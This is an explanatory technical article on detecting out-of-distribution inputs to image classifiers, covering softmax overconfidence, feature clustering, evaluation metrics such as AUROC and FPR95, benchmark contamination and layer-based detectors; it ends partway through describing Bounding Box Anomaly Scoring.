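# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs by how their features cluster

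## Shifted inputs, learned features and detection scores

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when a trained machine-learning model receives an input that differs from its training data. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign each picture one label from a fixed list. Developers usually train and test these networks on the assumption that every image they will receive comes from the same source as the training images. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-world assumption. Data from the training source are in-distribution (ID), and data from a different source are out-of-distribution (OOD). The assumption fails easily in practice. For instance, a driving system will eventually encounter an object absent from its training data, and the paper argues that it should then issue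 a warning and hand control to the driver.

### Why a classifier can be confident about an unfamiliar image

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, explain the difficulty with the example of a cat-versus-dog classifier that is shown an airplane. The network must answer "cat" or "dog", and training has tuned it only to the features that separate the two. If the main difference is pointed versus rounded outlines, the network may well answer "cat" with near certainty because an airplane has many pointed outlines, even though it looks like neither animal.

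That certainty is a number, and the arithmetic behind it explains a good deal. The network first computes one raw score per class, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

A cat-or-dog classifier's two probabilities add up to one for any input, so it can't assign any probability to "neither". The probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, so logits of 4 for cat and 0 for dog give cat 98%, as do 104 and 100. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, point to the exponential, which turns small additions to a logit into large changes in probability. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%.

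Networks built with ReLU, a common operation that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, can become more confident as inputs get further from the training data. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that, under a very mild condition, multiplying almost any input by a large enough factor pushes the confidence as close to 100% as one likes. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and computes a linear function (plus a constant) on each. As an input is scaled up, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the gap between the largest logit and the others grows with the scale, so the softmax confidence approaches 100%.

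Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not directly apply to images. Hein and colleagues still tested the idea on image classifiers, including one trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane and cat. They scaled up noise images until this classifier reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 8.1, and then forced the pixels back into the valid range. The classifier was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the resulting images.

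### Kinds of shift

The airplane is an example of semantic shift, a change of content in which the input belongs to none of the training classes. A blurred photograph of a dog is an example of covariate shift, a change of appearance that leaves the correct label the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the everyday example of night-time pictures shown to a model trained on daytime ones. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) defines the distinction formally for an image x and its label y. Under covariate shift, the distribution P(x) changes while P(y|x), the probability of each label given the image, stays fixed. Under semantic shift, the test and training sets have no labels in common.

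Most work on OOD detection aims to detect only semantic shift. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, treats a blurry image of a dog as still ID because a classifier should recognise the dog. Other researchers want a detector to flag changes of appearance too. Readers therefore need to know which differences a study counts as OOD before they can interpret its detection results.

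OOD data are also classed by how much they differ from the training data. Near-OOD data resemble the training data closely, and far-OOD data hardly at all. For the cat–dog classifier, a fox is near-OOD and an airplane is far-OOD. Zhang and colleagues count other collections of everyday objects as near-OOD for CIFAR-10. Their far-OOD images show digits, textures and scenery, which differ from CIFAR-10 in both content and low-level statistics, such as contrast and texture.

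The boundary between near-OOD and far-OOD data is not firm. For ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues found resemblance too ambiguous to judge, so they sorted the test sets by how well existing detectors performed on them. "Near" then means little more than "hard", so detectors are expected to do worse on near-OOD sets. *COOkeD* (2025) uses a different definition, in which near-OOD data differ only in content and far-OOD data differ in both content and appearance. Under that definition, a detector could do well on far-OOD data by reacting only to appearance.

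### Features and why they cluster

A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers at a chosen layer are the image's features. The layer that matters most here is the penultimate one, the last before the layer that outputs the class scores. In ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network, it holds 512 numbers, so every image becomes a point in a space of 512 dimensions. If h(x) stands for these features, the final layer computes the logit of class k as

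z_k = w_k · h(x) + b_k

where w_k is a list of weights for that class and b_k a constant.

Images of one class end up together because of this formula. The final layer has a single set of weights for "dog" that it uses for every dog, whatever the breed, pose or background. Training lowers the error by raising the dog logit above the others on all the dog photographs. The earlier layers can achieve that by sending those photographs to points that lie far along the direction of the dog weights, and hence near one another. The error keeps falling as the correct probabilities approach one, so training continues to draw each class together even after every training image has the right label.

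Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of network on seven image datasets, well past the point where the training error reached zero. The features within each class converged towards their class mean. The class means, measured from the overall mean, approached equal lengths and equal pairwise angles, with the angles as large as such an arrangement allows. The cosine of the angle between any two of C class means approaches −1/(C−1), which for ten classes gives an angle of about 96 degrees. The weights w_k also aligned with the class means. By the end of training, the network's decision rule was close to choosing the class with the nearest mean.

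Papyan and colleagues took these measurements on training images, but a detector has to deal with new ones. In *Pursuing Feature Separation Based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) plotted the features of test images from two CIFAR-10 classes and saw the same gathering around the class weights. They describe OOD features as scattered haphazardly through the space. Distance-based detection relies on this contrast, treating an input as suspect if its features lie far from every cluster. One popular measure, the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how widely the clusters spread in each direction. *ReMaD* (2026) states the assumption behind it, which is that the classifier has learned to cluster each class at its penultimate layer.

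The argument applies only to the training classes. Training does not determine where the features of an unseen class will fall, and they may fall within a known cluster. Li and colleagues deliberately produced such a case by training a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and then showing it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', because telling cats from trucks does not require the features that distinguish cats from dogs.

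### Scores, thresholds and the MSP baseline

Whatever a detector measures, it reduces each input to one number, the score S(x), and compares it with a threshold λ. With scores that run higher for more normal inputs, the rule is:

- accept x as ID if S(x) ≥ λ
- flag x as OOD if S(x) < λ

Developers can rarely foresee what OOD inputs will look like, so they usually choose the threshold λ from ID data alone. According to Wu and colleagues, developers set λ so that a large share of ID inputs, typically 95%, passes.

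The standard baseline, proposed by Hendrycks and Gimpel, scores each input by its maximum softmax probability (MSP), the highest class probability that the classifier gives, rather than by distances between features. Detection only requires ID inputs to score higher than OOD inputs, so MSP can work even when the probabilities are inaccurate. Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* that a CIFAR-10 classifier had an average MSP of 98% on its own test images and 84% on photographs of house numbers. An average of 84% is far too confident for images that belong to none of the classifier's classes, but it is still lower than 98%, so a threshold between the two will catch many of the house numbers.

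MSP has also proved hard to beat. Yang and colleagues compared nine detectors on ImageNet-OOD, a set of images they selected to differ from ImageNet in content but as little as possible in appearance. The newer methods improved very little on MSP. The added complexity of a feature-based detector is hard to justify if it does not outperform MSP.

### AUROC and FPR95

Two figures summarise how well a score separates ID from OOD inputs. A small invented example shows how to compute them. Suppose that a detector gives these scores to five ID and five OOD images, sorted from most to least normal:

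| Score | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source | ID | ID | OOD | ID | ID | OOD | ID | OOD | OOD | OOD |

AUROC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", equals the chance that a random ID input scores as more normal than a random OOD input. Five ID and five OOD images make 25 pairs. The OOD image at 0.95 scores below two ID images, the one at 0.72 scores below four, and the remaining three score below all five. So 2 + 4 + 15 = 21 pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC is 21/25, or 84%. A tied pair would count as half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold moves.

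FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. With only five ID images, accepting four would give just 80%, so the threshold has to drop to 0.61 to accept all five. Two of the five OOD images, which score 0.95 and 0.72, also pass, so FPR95 is 40%. Without the ID image at 0.61, the threshold could be 0.88, and only one OOD image would pass.

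The letters stand for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate". The definition just given treats ID as the positive class, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector has wrongly accepted. Liang, Li and Srikant defined the measure this way in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still does. The name misleads many readers because a detector's job is to find OOD inputs, so they take "positive" to mean "flagged".

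Papers differ on which class they count as positive. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, found papers that cite one another but switch between the two conventions without explanation. *OpenOOD* (2022) counted ID as positive, but version 1.5 of the benchmark counts OOD as positive. With OOD as the positive class, the threshold in the example must catch all five OOD images, so the detector flags everything at or below 0.95. Three of the five ID images score that low, so the false positive rate is 60% instead of 40%. AUROC stays at 84% because reversing both the classes and the scores leaves every pair in the same order.

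The two figures can also give different impressions of the same detector. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 90% for the digit classifier that averaged 91% confidence on noise, because real digits mostly scored even higher. For the dogs that landed among the cats, Li and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 53.7% with the Mahalanobis distance, hardly better than guessing. FPR95 is often the harsher test. The ImageNet classifier that Tang and colleagues started from had an average MSP of 80% on its own test images and only 36 to 48% on five outside collections. Despite this gap, its FPR95 on those collections was between 53 and 72%, because enough ImageNet photographs have a low MSP that a threshold admitting 95% of them also admits more than half of the outside images.

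### The order of the work

To build a detector from feature clusters, a developer first decides which shifts should raise an alarm and collects matching test images. The developer then chooses a network and a layer, and plots the features to see whether they form clusters. If they do, the next steps are to fit the clusters, score new inputs by their distance from them, set the threshold on in-distribution (ID) data and measure how well the scores separate ID inputs from shifted ones. If the separation is too small, further training can widen it. Finally, the developer tests whether the detector can distinguish images with new content from those with noise, blur or similar corruptions, which can move features even though the content is unchanged.

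## Deciding which shifts should raise an alarm and building the test set

Suppose the cat-versus-dog classifier receives a blurred photograph of a dog. Whether a detector should flag it depends on what the developer wants an alarm to mean. Researchers have pursued three goals, and a detector should treat this photograph differently under each.

### Three goals

Most researchers want a detector to flag inputs from new classes. Such a detector should accept a blurred picture of a dog, however strong the blur, as long as it still shows a dog. Zhang and colleagues defend this goal by arguing that a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars would not call a blurred dog unknown. They add that systems commonly withhold an answer when the detector flags an input, so flagging blurred pictures makes the system withhold answers that the classifier would have got right.

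Other researchers want to find the inputs that the model will get wrong. For them, the blurred dog should raise an alarm only if the classifier labels it "cat". A fox should always raise one, because "dog" and "cat" are both wrong. A sharp image of a dog should also raise one if the classifier labels it "cat", even though the data hasn't shifted.

Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, argue for something close to this. For them the practical question is whether a shift affects the model's behaviour, which a detector that looks only at the data cannot answer. Their score compares the direction of the shift with the directions in which the model is sensitive. Let p be the density of the training data, q the density of the new data and f one output of the model. The score is then

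S = −E_q[ ∇f(X) · ∇log( q(X) / p(X) ) ]

where E_q means the average over the new data. The gradient ∇f points in the direction in which a small change to the input raises the output fastest. The other gradient points towards inputs that have become relatively more common. A large shift at right angles to ∇f therefore contributes nothing. Kozyra and Reinert tried this on artificial data, shifting the inputs in different directions. The model's error and the size of the score both peaked when the shift followed the model's sensitive direction, while a score based on density alone hardly varied. Sensitivity is still only a stand-in for error, since a shift can change an output without making the answer wrong.

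The broadest goal is to detect any change in the data. Under this goal, the blurred dog raises an alarm even if the classifier gets it right, because the blur may come from a faulty lens. Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, point out that in some specialised imaging such a change can mean that the system has failed. They object to tying the alarm to one classifier, because each classifier would then reject different images from the same data, and a team without a good classifier would have no detector. Their method needs no classifier. It splits an image into a smoothed version and the fine detail that smoothing removes, and learns which detail normally accompanies which smoothed version. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution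 Detection*, also want detectors to catch every kind of shift, since changes of style or image quality can make a model's results unpredictable. The drawback is that someone has to deal with alarms about images that the classifier handles well.

### A test set with four groups

To find out which goal a detector serves, a developer needs test images that vary content and appearance separately. Four groups are enough: clean known classes, corrupted known classes, clean new classes and corrupted new classes. For the cat–dog classifier, these could be sharp dogs, blurred dogs, sharp foxes and blurred foxes. Each pair of groups gives an AUROC, here with the first-named group in the role of ID:

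| Comparison | What differs | What the AUROC reveals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharp dogs, sharp foxes | Content | How well the detector finds new content without help from appearance |
| Sharp dogs, blurred dogs | Appearance | The reaction to blur alone; 50% is ideal for finding new classes, 100% for finding any change |
| Blurred dogs, blurred foxes | Content | Whether new content remains detectable once every image is blurred |
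| Sharp dogs, blurred foxes | Both | Little by itself, since either difference could produce a high figure |
| Blurred dogs, sharp foxes | Both | Which difference counts for more; below 50%, blur looks more abnormal than a new class |
| Sharp foxes, blurred foxes | Appearance | Whether blur makes a new class look more normal or less |

A detector might have an AUROC of 90% on sharp dogs against sharp foxes but only 30% on blurred dogs against sharp foxes. The blurred dog would then look more abnormal than the sharp fox in 70% of pairs, and any threshold that catches 90% of the foxes would also flag at least two-thirds of the blurred dogs.

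If the goal is to find wrong answers, the developer instead sorts the dog images by whether the classifier got them right, then checks whether the misclassified dogs and the foxes score as less normal than the correctly classified dogs. For either goal, the dog and fox images should come from similar sources, and both corrupted groups should receive the same corruptions at the same strength. Otherwise, a comparison meant to test content will also reflect differences in appearance.

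### How researchers make the corrupted images

For corrupted known classes, researchers mostly use two ready-made sets, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made them by running programs over clean evaluation images. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) lists the 15 corruption types, which fall into four families:

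- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption type comes in five severities. Gaussian noise, for example, adds a random number to every pixel value, and the numbers are larger at higher severities. Every original image has 75 corrupted versions, which makes 750,000 images for CIFAR-10-C and 3.75 million for ImageNet-C.

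Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the corruptions as ranging from "negligible to pulverizing", and papers differ on whether to test the most severe level. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5 because the damage often obscures the object, whereas *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* uses only severity 5. If nobody can see the dog in a corrupted photo, the label "dog" no longer applies, and the image no longer fits the definition of covariate shift. A developer who still counts it as a known class will penalise a detector for a reasonable alarm. Results for each severity are therefore more useful than one average.

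Neither set contains new classes, so the developer has to run the same programs on the foxes. Each image has only one corruption, although a camera at night may produce noise and motion blur together. The CIFAR-10-C images are also just 32 × 32 pixels. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an earlier version of the Hendrycks and Dietterich paper, warns that robustness on such small images does not predict robustness on larger ones.

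Synthetic corruptions also cover only some of the ways real data shifts. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ten methods for predicting how well a model will perform on shifted data, using 29 datasets and 1,444 trained models. The methods worked on some kinds of shift, such as synthetic corruptions, but not on all the complex shifts found in real data. Predicting performance is only a related task, but the results give reason to doubt that a detector tested only on ImageNet-C will work on images from a new camera or country.

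### Known classes among the supposed outliers

The new-class groups have a different problem. Researchers usually take them from an existing collection whose labels match none of the training classes, but a label describes only part of a picture. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the common OOD test sets for ImageNet. They counted an image as OOD only if it showed no object from the 1,000 training classes, even in the background. Many images failed:

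| Test set | Content | Share showing a training class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Places | Scenery | 59.5% |
| Species | Plants, animals and fungi | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | Classes from ImageNet-21K, ImageNet's much larger parent collection | 41.6% |
| Textures | Patterned surfaces and objects | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | Mixed photographs | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist | Plants | 2.5% |

Some of this contamination is categorical, meaning the labels overlap. For instance, Places has a class "hayfield" and ImageNet has "hay". The rest is incidental, as when a photograph labelled "sky" contains a plane.

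When OOD test images contain ID objects, a better classifier can score worse. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of an empty desert road with a pole beside it. A strong classifier recognised the pole, which is an ImageNet class, so its high confidence counted as a mistake, while a weaker one missed the pole and was credited for its low confidence. Even a perfect detector that accepts 95% of ID images would accept 95% of the contaminated ones, so its FPR95 on Places could not fall below about 57%. When they removed the contaminated images from Species, the false positive rate improved by 25.6% for the MSP baseline and by 33.2% for the feature-based Mahalanobis distance, so contamination had understated the Mahalanobis detector's performance more.

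Their replacement, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), has 5,879 images in 64 classes. They checked each class against dictionary definitions and biological classifications, then looked at every image and discarded the doubtful ones. Sumatran orangutans, for example, could not count as new because ImageNet has an orangutan class. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a large set of industrial images, calls NINCO cleaner but rather small. It adds that models pretrained on huge datasets may already have seen images similar to the test outliers, which would inflate the models' scores.

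Mistakes also occur in choosing the data used to fit the detector. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) traced a poor near-OOD result to a class that was treated as OOD in the test even though the detector had been fitted on examples of it.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) shows that ImageNet also contains the reverse error. An earlier relabelling project had left 2,597 of the 50,000 validation images without a class. The team confirmed that 655 of them show something outside ImageNet's list of classes, such as an aquarium fish labelled "electric ray". Among 21 detectors tested on EVA02-L, a strong classifier, the lowest FPR95 was 65.0% on these images, compared with 16.9% on NINCO. Because the new images come from ImageNet itself, a detector cannot exploit a difference in source. But they are also unusually hard, because ImageNet's original labellers mistook them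 for training classes, so the gap does not measure the effect of source alone.

### Grading the shift: the sorites study

Cleaning a test set assumes that each image either belongs to a known class or does not. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare this problem to the sorites paradox: if someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time, nobody can say when it stops being a heap. Similarly, it is unclear whether an "African bush elephant" is new to a model that has learned "African elephant". They proposed measuring how far each image has shifted instead of deciding whether it is new.

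They graded 11.6 million images from ImageNet-21K using CLIP, a model that gives similar features to a picture and a matching caption. They used captions to train a matrix that splits CLIP's features into a content half, which should change when only the object in a caption changes, and an appearance half, which should change when only the style does. In each half, they measured the distance from an image to its tenth-nearest ImageNet image and divided the distances into eight levels, giving a grid of 64 cells. As a check, they classified ImageNet images with each half alone. The content half reached 67% accuracy, close to the 70% of the full features, while the appearance half reached only 7%.

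Long and colleagues then ran eight detectors on a ResNet-50, comparing each sufficiently large cell with ordinary ImageNet test images. They repeated the experiment on Syn-IS, a set of generated pictures with 5,000 images per cell and a wider range of styles. The table gives the average change in AUROC, in percentage points, for each additional level of shift:

| Detector | Content, real photographs | Appearance, real photographs | Content, generated | Appearance, generated |
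| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | +5.6 | −2.0 | +2.3 | +0.2 |
| KNN distance | +6.6 | −2.2 | +3.3 | +1.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | +3.5 | −2.0 | +2.7 | +2.9 |

On real photographs, the AUROC of most detectors rose by nearly 40 points from the smallest content shift to the largest, but fell slightly as appearance shifted. Long and colleagues suspect that modest changes in appearance obscure the content that detectors rely on. On the generated pictures, images in stronger styles, such as papercut, were easier for both distance-based scores to detect, presumably because the style had become abnormal. The Mahalanobis distance changed about as much with each level of appearance shift as with each level of content shift. This sensitivity to appearance is useful for detecting any change but a drawback for finding new classes.

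The grid covers only part of the four-way design. It has no group of known classes with altered appearance, so it can't show whether a detector would flag a papercut dog. The real photographs are also unevenly spread, since images with a large shift of one kind tend to have a large shift of the other. No image combined the smallest content shift with the largest appearance shift.

### The state of OpenOOD

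Researchers still usually compare detectors on OpenOOD. Version 1.5, from June 2023, was still the latest release in June 2026, although the code had grown to include more than 60 methods. The leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), has four standard benchmarks, which use CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a 200-class subset of ImageNet and all of ImageNet as in-distribution data. Two more benchmarks, for "full-spectrum" detection, also count corrupted and restyled images of known classes as in-distribution.

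Zhang and colleagues found no detector that performed best on every benchmark. On near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, the KNN distance had an AUROC of 90.6%, ahead of MSP at 88.0% and the Mahalanobis distance at 84.2%. On near-OOD images for ImageNet, MSP had the highest AUROC of the three at 76.0%, followed by KNN at 71.1% and Mahalanobis at 55.4%. The ImageNet figures need some caution because they average the results on NINCO and SSB-hard, and 41.6% of the SSB-hard images that Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected showed a training class.

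### Which data may be used for tuning

Most detectors have settings, such as the k in KNN. Developers can tune these on ID images held out from the final test and OOD images from classes that do not appear in it. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues set aside 1,000 ID images and 1,000 outliers from 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. Outliers used in training also need to come from classes absent from the test. The first version of OpenOOD let the classes of training outliers overlap with the test classes, which turned detection into ordinary classification of categories seen in training.

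Tuning on the test outliers inflates results because it fits the detector to outliers that a developer would not have in advance. Suppose one setting gives an AUROC of 95% on textures and 70% on unfamiliar animals, while another gives 85% on both. A researcher who tunes and tests on textures will choose the first setting and report 95%, but a user whose outliers are unfamiliar animals will get 70%. According to Zhang and colleagues, several well-known early methods were tuned on test data. Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best of 21 detectors separately for each test set to show how hard their images are. This also gives a best case that no user could count on.

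OpenOOD does not fully separate its tuning outliers from its test outliers. For CIFAR-10, the tuning outliers and part of the near-OOD test set both come from Tiny ImageNet. The classes differ, but a setting chosen on the tuning outliers could still score better on the test because the images share a source.

Corruptions used for tuning should also be kept separate from those used for testing. Hendrycks and Dietterich warn that fitting a model to their 15 standard test types would lead researchers to overestimate its robustness, so they supply four extra types for tuning, one per family. These include speckle noise, which is stronger in the brighter parts of an image, and spatter, which imitates rain or mud on the lens.

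## Choosing the network and the layer

A detector can only detect differences that are present in the features it receives. If the chosen layer produces the same features for a fox and a dog, no later step can tell them apart. The developer therefore has to choose a network, a layer and a way of summarising that layer's output before fitting any clusters.

### Extracting the features

To extract features, the developer runs each image through the trained network once (a forward pass), without changing the weights, and records the numbers at the chosen layer. In a convolutional network, most layers produce many channels, each holding the response of one learned filter at every position in the image. For a 224 × 224 pixel image, the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18 produces 512 channels on a 7 × 7 grid, or 25,088 numbers.

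Distances between such long lists would depend heavily on where the dog stands in the picture. Developers therefore usually pool each channel over all positions. If A_c[h, w] is the response of channel c at row h and column w of an H × W grid, average pooling gives

q_c = (1 / HW) Σ_h Σ_w A_c[h, w]

In ResNet-18, averaging each channel's responses over all positions produces the 512 penultimate features. This discards information about how the responses are distributed. For example, the responses 0, 0, 0, 8 and 2, 2, 2, 2 both average 2, although the first channel has one strong match and the second has a weak match at every position. Some detectors preserve this difference by recording the maximum, or the share of positions with a positive response.

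An optional last step scales the features to unit length by dividing them by √(Σ_c q_c²). The features (3, 4) and (6, 8) then both become (0.6, 0.8). Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues explain in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) that this keeps the relative pattern of the channels but makes a detector less sensitive to shifts that mainly change their overall size. If fog weakened every channel by the same proportion, the scaled features would not change. That would help a detector meant to find new classes, but a detector meant to find any change would miss the fog.

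### What each layer can reveal

Each position in a convolutional layer depends on a patch of the original image, and this patch is larger in deeper layers. Early layers therefore respond to edges, colours and fine textures, while deep layers can respond to whole objects and scenes.

The features change gradually with depth. In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) clustered the features at several depths of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They then asked a language model to name what set the images in each cluster apart. In the transformer's first block, the labels included "cool blue hues" and "warm red-orange tones". By the fifth block, they included clear skies and cloudy backgrounds.

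A layer's depth affects which shifts a detector can find. Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a network on ImageNet's dogs and tested it on other ImageNet photographs. In the early layers, dogs and non-dogs received similar scores, since both came from the same collection and had similar low-level statistics. CIFAR-10 photographs differed from images of house numbers at every layer. Early layers are therefore reasonable for detecting a faulty lens but poor for telling foxes from dogs. Late layers are better at the latter, although blur and noise can still move their features.

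### Feature collapse

In late layers, the network may map a new kind of input onto an existing cluster, which is called feature collapse. The dogs that Li and colleagues found among the cats are a partial example. According to *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021), collapse makes it impossible to detect such inputs from high-level features.

*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) shows how collapse arises in a simple linear model. Each input is x = y·a + s, where the label y is +1 or −1, a is the direction that separates the two classes, and s is variation unrelated to the label. The features are z = Ax, and training minimises the classification error plus a penalty on large weights. Any part of A that responds to directions other than a increases the penalty without reducing the error, so training removes it. A shift δ at right angles to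 a then barely changes the features (Aδ ≈ 0), so the detector misses it.

Something similar happened in a real network when Yang, Kar and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on six types of colon tissue. Its 2,048 features effectively varied in about five directions. Five directions are needed to separate six class means, so little variation was left to represent anything else.

A network can classify accurately and still have this problem. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) began with an example using two groups of points on a plane. The network mapped the plane onto a line, and a point far from both groups landed on one of them. The researchers then tested a model that classified CIFAR-10 with 93.6% accuracy. Its AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers was 49.8%, no better than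 guessing. A version constrained during training to roughly preserve distances between inputs reached an AUROC of 95.9%. The two versions also used different architectures, so the constraint may not account for the whole gain.

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes a partial check for collapse, where an OOD input gets the same features as an ID input. Two such inputs are the same distance from every centroid, so they receive the same score. If the scores of the two groups do not overlap, none of the tested OOD inputs has collapsed onto a tested ID input. Overlap does not prove collapse, because two points can be equally far from a centroid in different directions.

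Developers can sometimes avoid feature collapse without retraining. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) links feature collapse to neural collapse, the gathering of each class's features around their mean that Papyan and colleagues measured. The paper proposes a method that leaves the trained network unchanged. A simpler option is to take the features from an earlier layer, where the network has discarded less information.

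### An early-layer detector

Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues used the output of an early layer in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (2019). They argued that a layer trained to separate dogs from cats isn't necessarily good at separating both from everything else. For convolutional layers, they averaged the absolute response of each channel. They then fitted a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training data without needing examples from outside it.

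To choose the layer, they fitted one such model at every layer and measured its errors on an OOD dataset. The best layer was always an early one. For a 44-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, it was the thirteenth residual layer, whichever of four OOD datasets they used to choose it. For the same architecture trained on CIFAR-100, it was the ninth.

The results were strong for their time. With Tiny ImageNet as OOD data for the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the detector's FPR95 was 7.9%, compared with 36.2% for MSP and 68.4% for a Mahalanobis detector near the network's output. It also detected every image of pure noise.

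However, Abdelzad and colleagues used Tiny ImageNet as one of the datasets for picking the layer, so the comparison somewhat favors the detector. They had also shrunk its pictures to 32 × 32 pixels, and an early layer may pick up traces of the resizing. They did not test corrupted CIFAR-10 images, so their results don't show whether the detector would also flag a slightly noisy photograph of a known class.

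### Feature Space Singularity

Most distance-based detectors measure how far an input is from the known classes. Huang and colleagues instead measured its distance from the Feature Space Singularity, their name for a point around which OOD features gather.

The idea comes from watching features during training. Before training, a network with random weights places nearly all inputs close to one point, F*. Each training step changes the weights to move the training images' features away from that point. The same change also moves other images, but by different amounts. For a feature vector F(x), the movement is

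dF(x)/dt = −Σ_m Θ(x, x_m) g_m

Here x_m is a training image, and g_m is the gradient of the training error with respect to its features. The term Θ(x, x_m) measures how similarly the features of x and x_m respond to a change in the weights. For an image unlike any in the training set, Θ is small, so its features stay near F*. The score is the distance travelled:

FSSD(x) = ‖F(x) − F*‖

A larger value means a more normal input. Huang and colleagues estimated F* by averaging the features of random noise images. The full detector adds a small perturbation to each image, then combines the distances from several layers.

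The detector was tested on 80 sets of ImageNet photographs, one for each combination of 16 types of corruption and five strengths. The goal was to detect any change, so a blurred photograph of a dog counted as out-of-distribution. The detector had the highest average AUROC of the methods compared, and its performance varied least between corruption types. Every method did better as the corruption grew stronger.

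The detector scored lower on natural blur than on simulated blur. Its AUROC on celebrity portraits labelled "blurry" was 78.3%, compared with 73.9% for the Mahalanobis distance and 71.7% for MSP. Huang and colleagues suggest that the labels may be unreliable or that real blur may be harder to detect. For new content, tested on the dogs and non-dogs, the detector reached 93.1%, compared with 88.5% for MSP. It still separated these two groups when Huang and colleagues added mild noise to both, which corresponds to comparing blurred dogs with blurred foxes.

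These results depended on outlier examples. For each pair of datasets, the team used 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD images to set the layer weights and the perturbation size. OOD features also don't always gather around one point. Wu and colleagues described them as scattered, and under feature collapse they land inside a known class. A developer should therefore check where the features fall before relying on F*.

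### Boxes around clusters in several layers

Combining layers lets a detector use both appearance and content. Yahiaoui and colleagues do so with Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring, which needs no OOD examples for fitting. It works as follows:

1. Run the training images through the network. For each channel in the last two convolutional layers, record the minimum response, the maximum response and the share of positions with a positive response. Add the penultimate features, and scale everything except the shares to unit length.
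2. Within each class, cluster the images by their shares of positive responses. The number of clusters is the square root of the number of images, or about 70 for each CIFAR-10 class.
3. For each cluster, note the lowest and highest value that each recorded number takes. These limits form a box.
4. For a new image, take the boxes of the class that the network predicts. Count how many of the image's numbers fall outside each box, and keep the smallest count as the score.

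Written as a formula, the score for class k is

AS(x, k) = min over clusters c of class k of Σ_i 1[ φ_i(x) < L_c,i or φ_i(x) > U_c,i ]

where φ_i(x) is the image's i-th number, L_c,i and U_c,i are the limits of the box, and 1[...] equals one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. Suppose a box allows 0.1 to 0.4, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0 to 0.3. An image with the values 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 breaks one limit, so it scores 1. A second version of the score adds up the distances outside the limits, which gives 0.1 here.

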